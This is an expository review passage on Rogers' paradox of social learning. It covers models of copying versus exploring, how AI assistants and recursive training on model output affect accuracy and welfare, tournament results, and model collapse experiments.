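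The price also moves with random changes in the supply of the asset, so the uninformed traders cannot infer from it everything the informed traders know. Without this noise, the price would reveal all of that information, and nobody would pay to be informed. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing, and a trader would gain by paying. Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that a market with costly information and no noise has no equilibrium.

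Noise in their model has much the same effect as change in Rogers'. How much traders can learn from the price at equilibrium depends on the cost and quality of the information and on how much traders dislike risk. If noise increases, just enough additional traders become informed to offset it. Similarly, more frequent change (a higher u) increases the number of explorers in Rogers' population and leaves the copiers' accuracy at 1 − c.

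In one model, informed traders make part of their profit from uninformed ones, so each informed trader earns less as the number of informed traders grows. In the other, an extra explorer doesn't reduce what other explorers earn.

### Why the explore-or-copy model finds a gain

Tórtura and Fontanari found that copying raises average survival under a wide range of conditions, which seems to conflict with Rogers's finding. Much of the disagreement arises because they looked for the amount of copying that was best for the population, whereas Rogers asked where a population ends up when the more successful strategy spreads.

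The two models can produce the same result if the share of explorers is set the same way in both. Rogers' population also gains from copying if somebody fixes that share at its best value, averaging 0.81 instead of 0.70. The gain in the explore-or-copy model can disappear if agents choose for themselves whether to explore or copy.

When distortion is rare, however, the two models make different predictions. In Rogers' model, copiers always need explorers because every answer eventually goes out of date. In Tórtura and Fontanari's model, the true value never changes and survival filters out bad estimates, so a very large population can stop exploring altogether and still survive better than explorers do.

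The missing filter and the changing world both seem to matter here. In Rogers's model, successful individuals are no more likely than others to be copied. When he listed what might make culture useful, he began with a filter that favors copying them. But adding a filter doesn't necessarily help if the world still changes. In Deffner and McElreath's simulations, which had both a filter and a changing world, copying became almost universal but didn't make the population grow faster.

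### Asking an AI model

Many people now ask an AI model questions they would once have asked a neighbour. Le adds such a model to Rogers' population. Each of many separate facts changes with probability u per generation, where a generation is one release of the model. Some people find the answers themselves, at a cost c, and are always right. The rest ask the model, at almost no cost.

The next release of the model is then trained on text from both groups. A programmer who tests fillna() in a new version of pandas and posts the result adds fresh data, while one who asks the model and posts its answer adds a copy. A share s of the training text also comes directly from the model.

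If h is the share of people who explore, fresh data make up a share f = (1 − s)h of the training text. Le assumes that the model gives the right answer as often as its training text does. With k as the fidelity of copying, the chance that a copied fact is preserved, the next release has an accuracy of

a′ = (1 − u)[f + (1 − f)ka]

If copying is perfect (k = 1), this is Rogers' equation with f in place of L. People switch to whichever option has the higher payoff, so switching stops when a = 1 − c, and everyone's payoff is then 1 − c. This is the core of Le's Proposition 1. At c = 0.3, the model is then right 70 percent of the time, and people are no better off than before it existed.

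A developer therefore cannot raise the model's final accuracy by making it copy more faithfully. When copying improves, more people stop exploring, and accuracy falls back to 1 − c. Making exploration easier does raise final accuracy, because people then give up on an inaccurate model sooner.

Text written by the model makes no difference to that accuracy, but it increases the number of people who must explore:

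h = f / (1 − s)

With u = 0.05, c = 0.3 and perfect copying, f must be about 12 percent for the model to reach an accuracy of 0.70, below which it is not worth asking. If people write all the training text, 12 percent of them must explore. That share rises to 18 percent if the model writes 30 percent of the text, and to 31 percent if it writes 60 percent. Once the model writes more than about 88 percent, it cannot reach 0.70 even if everyone explores.

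Lossy copying also raises the required share of fresh data, f. If one copied fact in ten is lost (k = 0.9), f has to be about 29 percent instead of 12 percent. Even in a world that never changes, f has to be 19 percent, because fresh data must replace what copying loses. Rogers' paradox can therefore arise in an unchanging world if the copies are imperfect.

Le simulated the same system with 4,000 people and 4,000 facts. After the model arrived, the average payoff rose while most people were still exploring, then fell back to 0.70 as more of them relied on the model. The simulation needed more explorers than the formula predicts because each person wrote about one randomly chosen fact, which left some facts with no human-written text in a given generation.

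A real language model does not necessarily repeat claims in proportion to how often they appear in its training text, so Le also tried a model that always gives the majority answer. When a fact changes, such a model stays wrong until the new answer outnumbers the old one. Its accuracy still settled at 0.70, but the required share of fresh data rose from 12 to 32 percent.

Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky also simulated a population that can learn from an AI system. Le reports that they found the paradox persisted unless people could reject a failed answer and explore for themselves. Their AI system tracks the population's average and doesn't train on text from earlier models, so the paradox doesn't depend on such training.

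### Who gains when costs differ

So far we have assumed that exploring takes everyone the same effort. But an experienced pandas user can test a call in seconds, while a beginner may need an hour, and Le shows that such differences change the result. People explore if the effort is a smaller loss to them than the model's errors would be, and ask the model otherwise. The model's accuracy therefore settles at 1 minus the effort of exploring for the person to whom the two losses are equal.

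In Le's example, costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, and the model writes 30 percent of the training text. Its accuracy settles at 0.81. People with costs below 0.19 explore and earn the same as they would without the model. Somebody with a cost of 0.6 now earns 0.81 instead of 0.40. The population's average payoff rises from 0.70 without the model to 0.84 with it, and nobody is worse off.

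This seriously limits the paradox, since real people surely differ in how hard they find exploring. The gains still go to those who find it hardest, but those gains shrink as the model's own output makes up more of its training text. When that share reaches 60 percent, the model's accuracy falls to 0.76.

Le derived these results mathematically and checked them by simulating the same model, but did not test them with real users or trained AI models. The results also assume that the AI model learns only from text. An AI agent that runs the code before answering is an explorer, and if it can do this with little time and computing power, it supplies fresh data without anyone having to spend hours exploring.

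### How AI use can leave people worse off

In Rogers' paradox, the population ends up only as well off as it was before copying spread. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) describes a game in which the population can end up worse off, because people who rely on AI also lower the quality of what their partners get.

Two people work on a joint product, such as a report. Each can do their half themselves, leave it to an AI model, or do nothing. A half done by a person adds b/2 to what each partner receives and costs the person who does it c_h. A half done by AI adds g/2 and costs only c_a. AI work starts out as good as human work and gets worse as more people use it, because later models train on its output:

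g = b − mx

Here x is the share of people who use AI, and m is the strength of model collapse. Strategies spread according to the replicator equation.

Without AI, everyone works if b is greater than 2c_h. If it is smaller, a person's own return of b/2 doesn't cover the cost of working, so nobody does. Suppose that b is large enough for everyone to work, and that model collapse is strong enough for some people to go on working themselves after AI arrives. Switching to AI saves a person c_h − c_a, but the poorer work reduces their own payoff by (b − g)/2. They are indifferent when

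b − g = 2(c_h − c_a)

The partner also loses (b − g)/2, which at this point is equal to c_h − c_a. Each use of AI therefore costs the two partners together twice what it saves. Compared with a population without AI, the average payoff changes by

−x(c_h − c_a)

which is always negative. This is Baumann and colleagues' welfare-loss theorem. Their proof doesn't need the straight line for g. It works for any smooth curve on which AI gets worse with use, as long as human and AI work coexist in a stable mixture.

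If people worked alone and bore the whole loss of quality themselves, they would stop switching when b − g equaled c_h − c_a. The average payoff would then be the same as before AI, as in Rogers' paradox. The additional loss comes entirely from the half of the quality loss that falls on the partner.

The effect of AI is quite different for tasks that nobody would do without it. Baumann and colleagues illustrate the four cases with c_h = 2 and c_a = 1.5, and their formulas give these payoffs:

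| Task | Model collapse | Who uses AI in the end | Average payoff without AI | Average payoff with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody would do it without AI (b = 3.5) | weak (m = 0.4) | everyone | 0 | 1.60 |
| Nobody would do it without AI (b = 3.5) | strong (m = 2) | a quarter; the rest do nothing | 0 | 0.38 |
| Everyone would do it without AI (b = 4.5) | weak (m = 0.4) | everyone | 2.50 | 2.60 |
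| Everyone would do it without AI (b = 4.5) | strong (m = 2) | half; the rest work themselves | 2.50 | 2.25 |

The examples, from top to bottom, are automatic transcription, code documentation, help with medical diagnosis, and work such as journalism, fiction and scientific research. The third case can also lower the average payoff, because when everyone uses AI, the average rises only if the saving, c_h − c_a, is larger than the loss of quality, m.

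Habits can make the loss worse. Baumann and colleagues also consider people who divide their time between a routine task, where AI helps, and a task of the fourth kind, and must handle both in the same way. In their example, AI reduces the average payoff by 0.12 if people spend all their time on the fourth kind of task. If they spend 56 percent of their time on the routine task, the reduction is 0.75, about half of what they would earn without AI. They adopt AI because it helps with the routine task, and then use it for the other task too. Once the routine task takes up more than about 63 percent of their time, AI makes them better off, because without it they would have given up on both tasks.

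Baumann and colleagues conclude that society would be better off without generative AI wherever some people still do the work themselves at equilibrium. This conclusion compares no AI use with the amount people use at equilibrium. But in their equations, the best outcome has some people using AI, a quarter as many as at equilibrium. In the fourth case, the average payoff would be 2.53 if one person in eight used it, slightly more than without AI.

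They also treat a stable mixture of human and AI work as a sign of harm, which holds only if everyone has the same costs. Someone who saves more by using AI than the b − g their partner loses raises the total payoff, and with enough such people the average can rise too. In Le's example with unequal costs, a population with a stable mixture of explorers and people who ask the model is better off than the population without one.

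The theorem is about a mathematical game, and Baumann and colleagues did not test it on real users. Whether it applies to a given task depends mainly on whether AI gets that much worse as more people use it. A developer whose new model is worse than the last one can keep offering the last one. This would stop the decline if the world stayed the same, but the old model's answers gradually become outdated as the world changes.

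## What lets copying help the whole population?

In Rogers' model, everyone ends up with the explorers' payoff, 1 − c. As long as some pure explorers remain, the population's payoff can rise only if theirs does.

According to Kameda and Nakanishi, in *Does Social/Cultural Learning Increase Human Adaptability?*, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson concluded in 1995 that Rogers' paradox holds as long as copying only spares copiers the effort of exploring. Copying raises the average payoff only if it also makes exploration easier or more accurate. On Rogers' graph, the explorers' line then rises as copying becomes more common, and it crosses the copiers' line at a higher payoff.

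### Making exploration cheaper or more accurate

Exploration takes less effort if agents can choose when to do it. *Culture the engine of human adaptation*, from the Leakey Foundation, describes agents that explore when doing so is easy and accurate, and copy otherwise.

Suppose that exploring lowers an agent's payoff by 0.05 half the time and by 0.55 the other half, so the average reduction is still 0.3, and that the world changes with probability u = 0.05 as before. Every agent explores when the reduction is small and copies when it is large. Half the population is then exploring at any time, which keeps copied answers right 90 percent of the time. Explorers get 0.95 and copiers get 0.90, so the average payoff is 0.93 instead of 0.70. No agent gains by switching, because copying when the reduction is small would give 0.90 instead of 0.95, and exploring when it is large would give 0.45 instead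 of 0.90.

In Le's example where exploring is harder for some people than for others, the gains went to those who found it hardest. Here, exploring is sometimes easy and sometimes hard for every agent, so everyone gains.

Copying can also give an explorer a better starting point. The Leakey Foundation gives the example of a bow, whose length, width and curvature all affect how well it shoots. A small random change to a copied bow improves it about half the time, unless the design is already the best possible. Large improvements are much harder to find by trial and error, so someone who starts from a plain stick is unlikely to make as good a bow in one lifetime.

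Van der Post, Franz and Laland (2016), in *Skill learning and the evolution of social learning mechanisms*, question whether copying replaces exploration. They simulated 100 foragers in a landscape with 250 kinds of food, some of which take practice to process. In one version, a forager that saw a neighbour eating something became more likely to try it. In another, watching a neighbour directly improved the forager's skill. Both kinds of copying were useful in a wide range of environments. The foragers kept learning firsthand because they still had to handle the food themselves.

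In the same simulations, not every social influence helped. Foragers that merely stayed together, and so fed in the same places, found no more food than they would have alone.

### Copying first and exploring if the copy fails

Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed a strategy that combines copying and exploring in a fixed order. The agent copies an answer, checks it, and explores only if the answer fails. If p_copy is the chance that the copy is right and p_explore is the chance that exploring succeeds, the agent ends up with the right answer with probability

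1 − (1 − p_copy)(1 − p_explore)

because it stays wrong only if both attempts fail. With a 70 percent chance of a right copy and a 50 percent chance of successful exploration, it is right 85 percent of the time.

The next generation then has better demonstrators to copy. If everyone uses the strategy, the share of agents who are right, a, settles where

a = 1 − [1 − (1 − u)a](1 − p_explore)

With u = 0.05 and p_explore = 0.5, that share is 95 percent, although only half of the agents would find the right answer by exploring alone. Each agent that succeeds adds a right answer that others can copy until the world changes, and those that fail leave the next generation no worse off.

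The gain is also large in Rogers' example, where exploring always succeeds but lowers an agent's payoff by 0.3. Everyone ends up right, and only the 5 percent whose copies are out of date need to explore in each generation. The average payoff is 0.985, compared with 0.70 when everyone explores. The 0.985 average leaves out the payoff agents lose by checking their copies, a loss that can tempt them to skip the check.

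Enquist and colleagues found that critical social learning always does better than pure copying and typically better than pure exploring. It is also stable against invasion unless copying is very unfaithful, the environment changes a great deal, or copying carries a much larger fitness penalty than exploring. How often exploring succeeds makes little difference to this.

Later models produced exceptions. *Cognitive culture*, a review by Rendell, Fogarty and colleagues (2011), reports that pure copying can beat critical social learning when exploring carries a large fitness penalty and many answers work reasonably well. The review compares this with choices such as baby names and pet breeds. It also describes models in which agents live in different places and copying eliminates exploration, with disastrous results when the environment changes.

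The strategy also requires agents to recognise failure. The old fillna() call stops with an error, so a coding agent knows to start exploring, but code that relies on the old default in groupby() runs without an error, so the agent has no reason to look further.

### Copying the majority or the most successful

An agent that cannot check an answer can still be careful about whom it copies. One rule is to follow the majority. *Cognitive culture* illustrates this with a standard model by Boyd and Richerson in which each agent looks at three random demonstrators. If two of the three give an answer, a random copier adopts it with probability 2/3. A conformist copier adopts it with probability 2/3 + D/3, where D is the strength of its bias. If p is the share of the population with that answer, the share in the next generation is

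p′ = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The last factor is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so common answers become more common and rare ones disappear.

Another rule is to copy whoever is doing best. If the right answer is what makes people successful, this gives the right answer an advantage however rare it is. The simplest version of such a bias, with strength B, is

p′ = p + Bp(1 − p)

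which has the same form as the replicator equation. Repeating both calculations for ten generations shows how differently the rules treat a right answer that starts out rare:

| Copying rule | Share with the right answer after ten generations, starting from 10 percent | Starting from 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 percent | 60 percent |
| Conformist (D = 0.5) | less than 0.1 percent | 97 percent |
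| Biased towards the right answer (B = 0.3) | 66 percent | 98 percent |

Copying the majority works well when most people are already right, because it removes scattered errors. But just after the world changes, the new right answer is rare, and copying the majority eliminates it. Copying the successful can spread a new answer. This works only if copiers can see who is successful and if the answer caused that success.

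Both rules reduce variety. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* examined contests in which entrants could read and reuse each other's code. Half of the entries scored above 0.9 for similarity to the current leader, on an index where 1 means identical. Only 3.8 percent of entries were at least half new lines. Entrants were copying the best program and making small changes to it, which improves a design effectively but leaves few people working on a different one.

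People may not need separate mental rules for copying the majority and copying the successful. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* argues that both can result from ordinary learning about which cues lead to rewards.

Neither rule solves Rogers' paradox by itself. Kameda and Nakanishi point out that letting copiers follow the majority of several demonstrators changes the copiers' payoff but not the explorers'. As long as some agents explore without observing others, better copying only changes how many of these explorers remain.

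### A tournament of copying strategies

All these rules came from researchers who chose a few strategies and calculated how well each would do. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, instead offered a €10,000 prize for the best strategy anyone could design. They received 104 entries, mostly from academics but also from high school students.

Each simulation had 100 agents and 100 possible behaviours. A few behaviours had very high payoffs, most had low ones, and each payoff could change at any time. In every round, an agent made one of three moves. Innovate (exploration) revealed the exact payoff of a random behaviour the agent did not know. Observe (copying) showed the agent what another agent was doing and roughly what payoff it received. Exploit used a behaviour the agent already knew, and was the only move that produced a payoff.

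An agent therefore gave up one round of earnings whether it explored or copied. This removed the advantage that makes copying spread in Rogers' model. Each agent had a 1 in 50 chance of dying each round, and the survivors with the highest average earnings over their lives were the most likely to have offspring, which usually inherited their strategy.

Copying was also unreliable. Under the standard conditions, 5 percent of the time a copier picked up a random behaviour instead of the one it saw, and the payoff it observed was always slightly wrong. In the first stage of the tournament, agents learned nothing new from 53 percent of their Observe moves, mostly because they saw a behaviour they already knew.

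The top strategies still relied on copying. The strategies first competed in pairs, and the ten best then competed together under a wide range of conditions. Both the winner, discountmachine (by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap), and the runner-up used Observe for nearly all of their learning.

Both strategies also allowed for stale copies. They estimated what a behaviour would pay now as

r(1 − q)^i + r̄[1 − (1 − q)^i]

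where r is the payoff the agent remembers, i is the number of rounds since it learned it, q is the estimated chance per round that a payoff changes, and r̄ is the average payoff of all behaviours. Suppose an agent remembers a payoff of 10 from 20 rounds ago, and the average is 2. If payoffs change 1 percent of the time, the estimate is 8.5. If they change 10 percent of the time, it is only 3.0, and the agent has good reason to look for something else.

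Successful strategies spent few rounds learning, and did much of it just after payoffs dropped. Among the finalists, only discountmachine also used discounting to weigh the future value of learning against the value of earning now.

### Why noisy copying still won

Agents playing Exploit usually chose the best behaviour they knew, so the behaviours available to copy had already been selected for high payoffs. This helped copiers even when they could not tell how well a behaviour paid. The tournament drew payoffs from an exponential distribution, so the best of two random behaviours pays on average 1.5 times as much as a single one, and the best of five about 2.3 times as much. An explorer got a single random behaviour, so even an agent that copied at random had a large advantage.

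The organisers confirmed this by running simulations without the filter, in which copying did poorly. They also rewrote discountmachine to learn only by exploring, and it came last. Against the original, this version could establish itself only when each payoff had a 50 percent chance of changing every round.

In Tórtura and Fontanari's model, death does the filtering. In the tournament, demonstrators did it themselves by picking the best of several options.

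Copying errors also did less damage. A copier that made an error got a random behaviour, much as an explorer would, but with a false idea of its payoff. It could then try that behaviour and go back to another if the result was disappointing. *Cognitive culture* partly attributes copying's success to this ability to switch. Tórtura and Fontanari's agents cannot switch in this way.

Error rates as high as 50 percent barely affected the ranking in the tournament. But the errors were random, and the agents had no reason to mislead anyone, so the tournament is weak evidence of how copying would do if demonstrators chose which false answers to show.

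### Did the winners help the population?

Strategies that ranked higher in the tournament tended to produce lower average payoffs when the organisers filled a population with just one strategy. Strategies that only copied could invade a population that did some exploring, use what the explorers found, and lower the average payoff.

The copiers also depended on sometimes picking up the wrong behaviour, because these errors introduced new behaviours. When the organisers removed the errors, strategies that learned only by copying could no longer maintain high payoffs in a population of their own. They still won against the other finalists, which supplied the new behaviours.

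Among the ten finalists competing together, more copying went with higher average payoffs, but the correlation was only 0.16. Among poorly performing strategies, it was −0.71. The organisers concluded that copying must be well timed to help a population. That seems right, but a correlation of 0.16 is modest support for the idea that good timing is enough to make copying help.

In a follow-up study of variety, *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011) distinguished the behaviours that agents knew from those they used. When more than about 70 percent of learning was copying, the agents between them usually knew all 100 behaviours, but most used just one or two. Knowledge sometimes lasted for hundreds of generations because many agents held a copy of it.

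This unused knowledge helps when the favourite behaviour stops working, because agents can switch to another without rediscovering it. Unlike the conformist copiers, these agents remember alternatives to the behaviour they are using. But the population still needs a source of new behaviours. In further simulations with only copying and no copying errors, the amount of knowledge fell almost to zero.

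### A test with students

Kameda and Nakanishi tested Rogers' prediction on 300 students at Hokkaido University. The students played a computer game in which a rabbit hid in one of two nests. They guessed its location 60 times and earned 30 yen for each correct guess. The rabbit moved in 20 percent of the rounds, and players did not find out after a guess where it had been.

Students could use a search machine that would make them right 67 percent of the time if they relied on it alone. The machine was free for some students and cost others 15 yen per search. Some students played alone, while others played in groups of six and saw, for free, what three other members had guessed in the previous round.

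The groups earned more than the students who played alone, although Rogers' model predicts that they would not. The difference was small but statistically significant. When searching cost money, group members searched less often than solitary players but were about as accurate.

I would give the version with paid searches little weight as a test of Rogers' model. A search cost 15 yen and raised a solitary player's chance of guessing correctly from 50 to 67 percent. That was worth about 5 yen in that round, and only about 13 yen in total even if the player kept using the result in later rounds. Explorers in Rogers' model do better than agents who know nothing, but solitary players in this version would have earned more by guessing without searching. The groups may have earned more than solitary players partly because they wasted less money on searches.

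Kameda and Nakanishi's computer simulations avoid this problem. In one example, searching reduced an agent's payoff by 5.4 percent of the benefit of being right, and every agent searched when copying was impossible. When copying was possible, fewer than 5 percent searched, yet the average payoff was higher. Copying also raised the average payoff for every other combination of search cost and rate of change that they tried.

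They attribute the difference to explorers who pay attention to others. In Rogers' model, an explorer ignores what everyone else does. In their model, an agent whose own search gives an unclear result can copy what others did instead. Copying therefore makes explorers more accurate, which meets Boyd and Richerson's condition.

*Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* reports that several research groups have found people copying less than would maximise their own payoff. In Rogers' model, this reluctance would help the population, which does best with more explorers than it has at equilibrium.

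### An AI system that learns from everyone

Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, simulated 1,000 people to test whether an AI system would change Rogers' result. In the simulation, which used Deffner and McElreath's rates, the world changed in 1 percent of steps, and the right behaviour raised the chance of surviving a step from 85 to 93 percent. New people usually inherited the learning strategy of a survivor.

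Explorers find the right behaviour 66 percent of the time, which the penalty for exploring reduces to about 63 percent. Multiplying this by the 93 percent chance of survival gives 0.58, the level a population of explorers reaches in the long run. Collins and colleagues use this number to measure how well the population understands its world.

They then added an AI system that people can ask without a penalty. After each step, it adopts the population's current mix of behaviours, so it is right as often as the average person. The population's level remained at 0.58, as Rogers' model would predict, because asking such a system is like copying a randomly chosen person. Making the AI more reliable than human demonstrators, or giving it a smaller penalty than copying them, made no difference.

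**Deciding before or after seeing the answer.** Collins and colleagues compared two ways of using the AI more carefully. In one, people could ask the AI only when it was more likely to be right than their own exploration. They used it much less, but the level stayed at 0.58. The rule takes effect when asking the AI becomes worse than exploring, and people who then explore get only what other explorers get.

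In the other version, called critical social learning, people asked the AI first and explored if its answer failed. This raised the population's level. If everyone does this, the equations give a level of about 0.89 when the world changes 1 percent of the time and about 0.71 when it changes half the time. The simulations also showed a smaller gain in a rapidly changing world, where the AI's answers are more often out of date.

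In this model, being able to reject a particular wrong answer would thus raise the population's level. A warning about an AI system's average accuracy would not, though it would help individuals decide whether to ask it. However, the simulated people always find out whether an answer has worked, without any penalty, whereas Collins and colleagues cite evidence that real users sometimes believe an AI's answer is correct when it isn't.

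**How often the AI updates.** In the basic simulations, the AI learns from the population at every step. Collins and colleagues also tested less frequent updates in a population of critical social learners. Above a certain frequency, updating more often made almost no difference, so a developer could save the expense. Below that frequency, the population's level fell, and it fell further when the world changed faster.

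**An AI that explores.** An AI system can also find things out for itself, for example by running code. If exploring took few resources and usually succeeded, the population's level rose substantially, even if people did not check the AI's answers. If exploring took few resources but usually failed, the AI explored often and gave bad answers to everyone who asked. The population's level fell as a result, unless people were already checking what the AI told them.

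In the last set of simulations, each question a person asked the AI reduced their own chance of exploring successfully by a tenth, so after seven questions that chance was less than half of what it had been. Even critical social learners ended up at a lower level than they would have without this loss of skill, because their own exploration was less likely to succeed when the AI was wrong.

The level stayed high if people could also learn from other people, which carried a larger payoff penalty than learning from the AI but did not reduce their skill. The population gradually came to prefer human demonstrators. Withdrawing the AI after a period of use also brought a population back from the low level to the high one. Nothing in the model restores a person's lost skill, so recovery presumably comes from new people who have never used the AI.

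The loss of a tenth per question is assumed for illustration. Real users might lose skill more slowly, regain it with practice, or learn to explore better by working with an AI.

### Directing people to the right source

Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, extended these simulations with three AI systems and people who differed in how well they explored. One system learned only from explorers, another only from copiers, and the third from everyone. The population settled at 0.578 when people chose sources at random and reached 0.926 when an "orchestrator" told each person whether to explore or whom to copy.

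The orchestrator had much more information than a single AI's average accuracy, which is why this result differs from the finding that deciding in advance does not help. It tracked how well every person and AI system was doing, so it could send good explorers to explore and everyone else to the best source available to them. That makes exploration more accurate on average, as Boyd and Richerson's condition requires. The simulation assumes that somebody can collect all this information and that people follow the advice.

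Bhatt and colleagues also tried orchestration with 80 real people, who answered mathematics questions and could hand them over to an AI model or another person. Participants who decided for themselves when to hand over a question got 58 percent right, slightly less than the 60 percent that people in a pilot study got without help. Suggestions about whom to ask raised this to about 61 percent. Accuracy reached 65 percent when participants also had to hand over the next question on a topic after getting one wrong on their own.

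## What happens to knowledge when models train on other models' output?

Collins and colleagues' simulations represent the AI system by little more than one number, the share of the population that is right. A real language model holds many facts, and a successor trained on its output may learn some and miss others. Model collapse happens when these losses accumulate over generations of models.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed model collapse in OPT-125m, a small Meta language model with 125 million weights. They trained the model on Wikipedia articles, had it continue passages from those articles, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated the process. Later models predicted real articles less well and wrote stranger text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote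 about church architecture, while the fifth-generation model mentioned translations into more than 100 languages. The decline was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data.

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, when models lose rare content, from late collapse, when their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. Rare content can disappear even if every model learns its training data perfectly. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a fair die. Suppose somebody rolls it ten times without getting a 2, then reweights the die to match those rolls. The probability of a 2 is now zero, so further rolls will never produce one. Ten rolls of a fair die miss at least one face 73 percent of the time.

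### How serious is model collapse?

In many early experiments, each new model was trained only on the previous model's output. In practice, developers can also keep their older data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models no longer collapse if synthetic data (data generated by models) accumulate alongside the original data instead of replacing them.

Mathematical work mostly supports this, under certain conditions. In the simple statistical models of *Lost in Retraining* (2025), a single outside data point may be enough to prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. But the proof needs some standard assumptions, and without them collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly. In *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, Borkar (2025) finds that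 even a minor outside source changes the long-run outcome, though he still calls the result "degeneration".

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that the popular picture of collapse is misleading. They read 28 publications and found eight definitions of collapse, ranging from any increase in error to the disappearance of rare data. The version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, is titled *Multiple Definitions & Unrealistic Assumptions of Model Collapse Distract from Real World Threats*.

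Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same result counts as collapse. In an experiment with image generators, a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse, but *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, which Schaeffer co-wrote, treats the levelling off as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

Schaeffer and colleagues consider a catastrophic decline unlikely because developers keep real data and keep improving their filters. They also calculate how long total collapse would take in a simple model like the die, where each generation re-estimates the odds from a sample. The number of generations until only one outcome remains is proportional to the sample size times the variety of the original data. With a sample as large as all the text on the web, collapse would take trillions of generations.

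This is reassuring about total collapse but not about rare facts. A word that appears once in a large corpus has a 37 percent chance of being missing from a random resample of the same size. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that models will lose some rare data and say that nobody knows how much or how quickly. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, a position paper on the other side of the debate, warns that collapse threatens low-resource communities. The two papers disagree about how alarming collapse is, but agree that it would mainly affect data that is already scarce.

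Simple counts can also fail to show that rare knowledge is disappearing. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained successive image generators on a mixture of real and generated pictures of clothing and accessories. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share. Zhang and colleagues had added random noise to some of the generated pictures, which caused the classifier to label other items as bags and made typical bags less typical.

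Most of this debate assumes that the right answers stay the same. An archive of old text helps a model remember how fillna() used to work, but it doesn't include later changes to pandas.

### Loss and staleness in one equation

Le combines forgetting and change in a single equation. Let q be the share of facts for which a model has the right answer. Its successor trains on fresh data and on the model's output. The successor has the right answer to a question if the fresh data supply it, which has probability φ. Otherwise, it has the right answer only if its predecessor had it, the copied text preserved it (probability k), and it is still true (probability 1 − u). This gives

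q′ = φ + (1 − φ)k(1 − u)q

and the share settles at

q = φ / [1 − (1 − φ)k(1 − u)]

Suppose fresh data supply 40 percent of the facts in each generation, and copying preserves 90 percent of the remaining facts that the previous generation had. If the facts never change, the lineage ends up with 0.4 / 0.46, or 87 percent of them. If a fifth of the facts change in each generation, the share falls to 0.4 / 0.568, or 70 percent.

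Some of the missing answers are outdated and others are gone. If z is the share of facts for which the model gives an outdated answer, then approximately

z′ = (1 − φ)k(uq + z)

because an outdated answer survives only if fresh data don't correct it and copying preserves it. Solving both equations for φ = 0.4 shows how differently loss and change affect a lineage:

| Fidelity of copying (k) | Rate of change (u) | Right | Outdated | Lost |
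|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 87 percent | 0 percent | 13 percent |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 70 percent | 17 percent | 13 percent |
| 1 | 0 | 100 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| 1 | 0.2 | 77 percent | 23 percent | 0 percent |

When facts change, the lineage doesn't lose more answers. It still has an answer for 87 percent of the facts, but almost one in five of those answers is now wrong. Better copying recovers the lost answers, but half of them are out of date. A user may find an outdated answer worse than a missing one, since the model gives no sign that it is outdated.

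The share of facts that fresh data supply, φ, differs from the fresh share of the training text, f. Suppose a word makes up one in 10,000 words of human writing, and a training corpus has 30,000 words. If 10 percent of the corpus is fresh, the fresh part has a 26 percent chance of containing the word. The chance rises to 59 percent with 30 percent fresh text and to 78 percent with 50 percent. For a word ten times rarer, the three figures are 3, 9 and 14 percent. Fresh data therefore resupply common knowledge in almost every generation, while rare knowledge has to survive several rounds of copying before it is supplied again.

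### Counting the words that disappear

To test the part about loss, Le used models simple enough that he could count what they had learned. A word-trigram model predicts each word mainly from the two before it, using counts from its training text. Le trained one on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, had it generate new text, and trained the next model on that text. In some lineages, each new corpus included fresh sentences from the book. He ran each lineage for 12 generations, repeated it five times with different random numbers, and did the same with *Moby-Dick*.

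He compared the results with neutral drift, a concept from population genetics. A gene variant that is neither helpful nor harmful can still become rarer or more common, because each generation is a random sample of the one before. In a finite population, some variants eventually disappear by chance, and they return only if migrants bring them back. Words in a corpus can also disappear by chance, and they return only if fresh sentences contain them. A word that appears five times has less than a 1 percent chance of being absent from the next sample, compared with 37 percent for a word that appears once.

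To predict the effect of drift, Le left out the language model and drew each generation's synthetic words at random from the previous corpus. This prediction has no adjustable numbers that he could have fitted to the results. The table shows the Darwin lineages after 12 generations, where a rare word is any word outside the 1,000 most common:

| Training text in each generation | Rare words kept | Predicted by drift | Rare words in the fresh part alone |
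|---|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 20 percent | 20 percent | none |
| 10 percent fresh | 49 percent | 49 percent | 15 percent |
| 30 percent fresh | 75 percent | 75 percent | 40 percent |
| 50 percent fresh | 86 percent | 86 percent | 60 percent |

The prediction was off by at most 3 percentage points for both books in all 12 generations. Without fresh text, the last model in the lineage generated sentences such as "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept."

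Copying also helped preserve rare words. With 30 percent fresh text, the fresh part alone contained 40 percent of the rare words, but the lineage kept 75 percent because copied text carried over words from earlier generations. When Le kept every past corpus, no rare words were lost, as expected when the original text stays in the training data.

The close match is less surprising than it looks, because a trigram model generates words at roughly the rates at which it counted them and can do little except drift. Neural networks can go wrong and recover in more ways.

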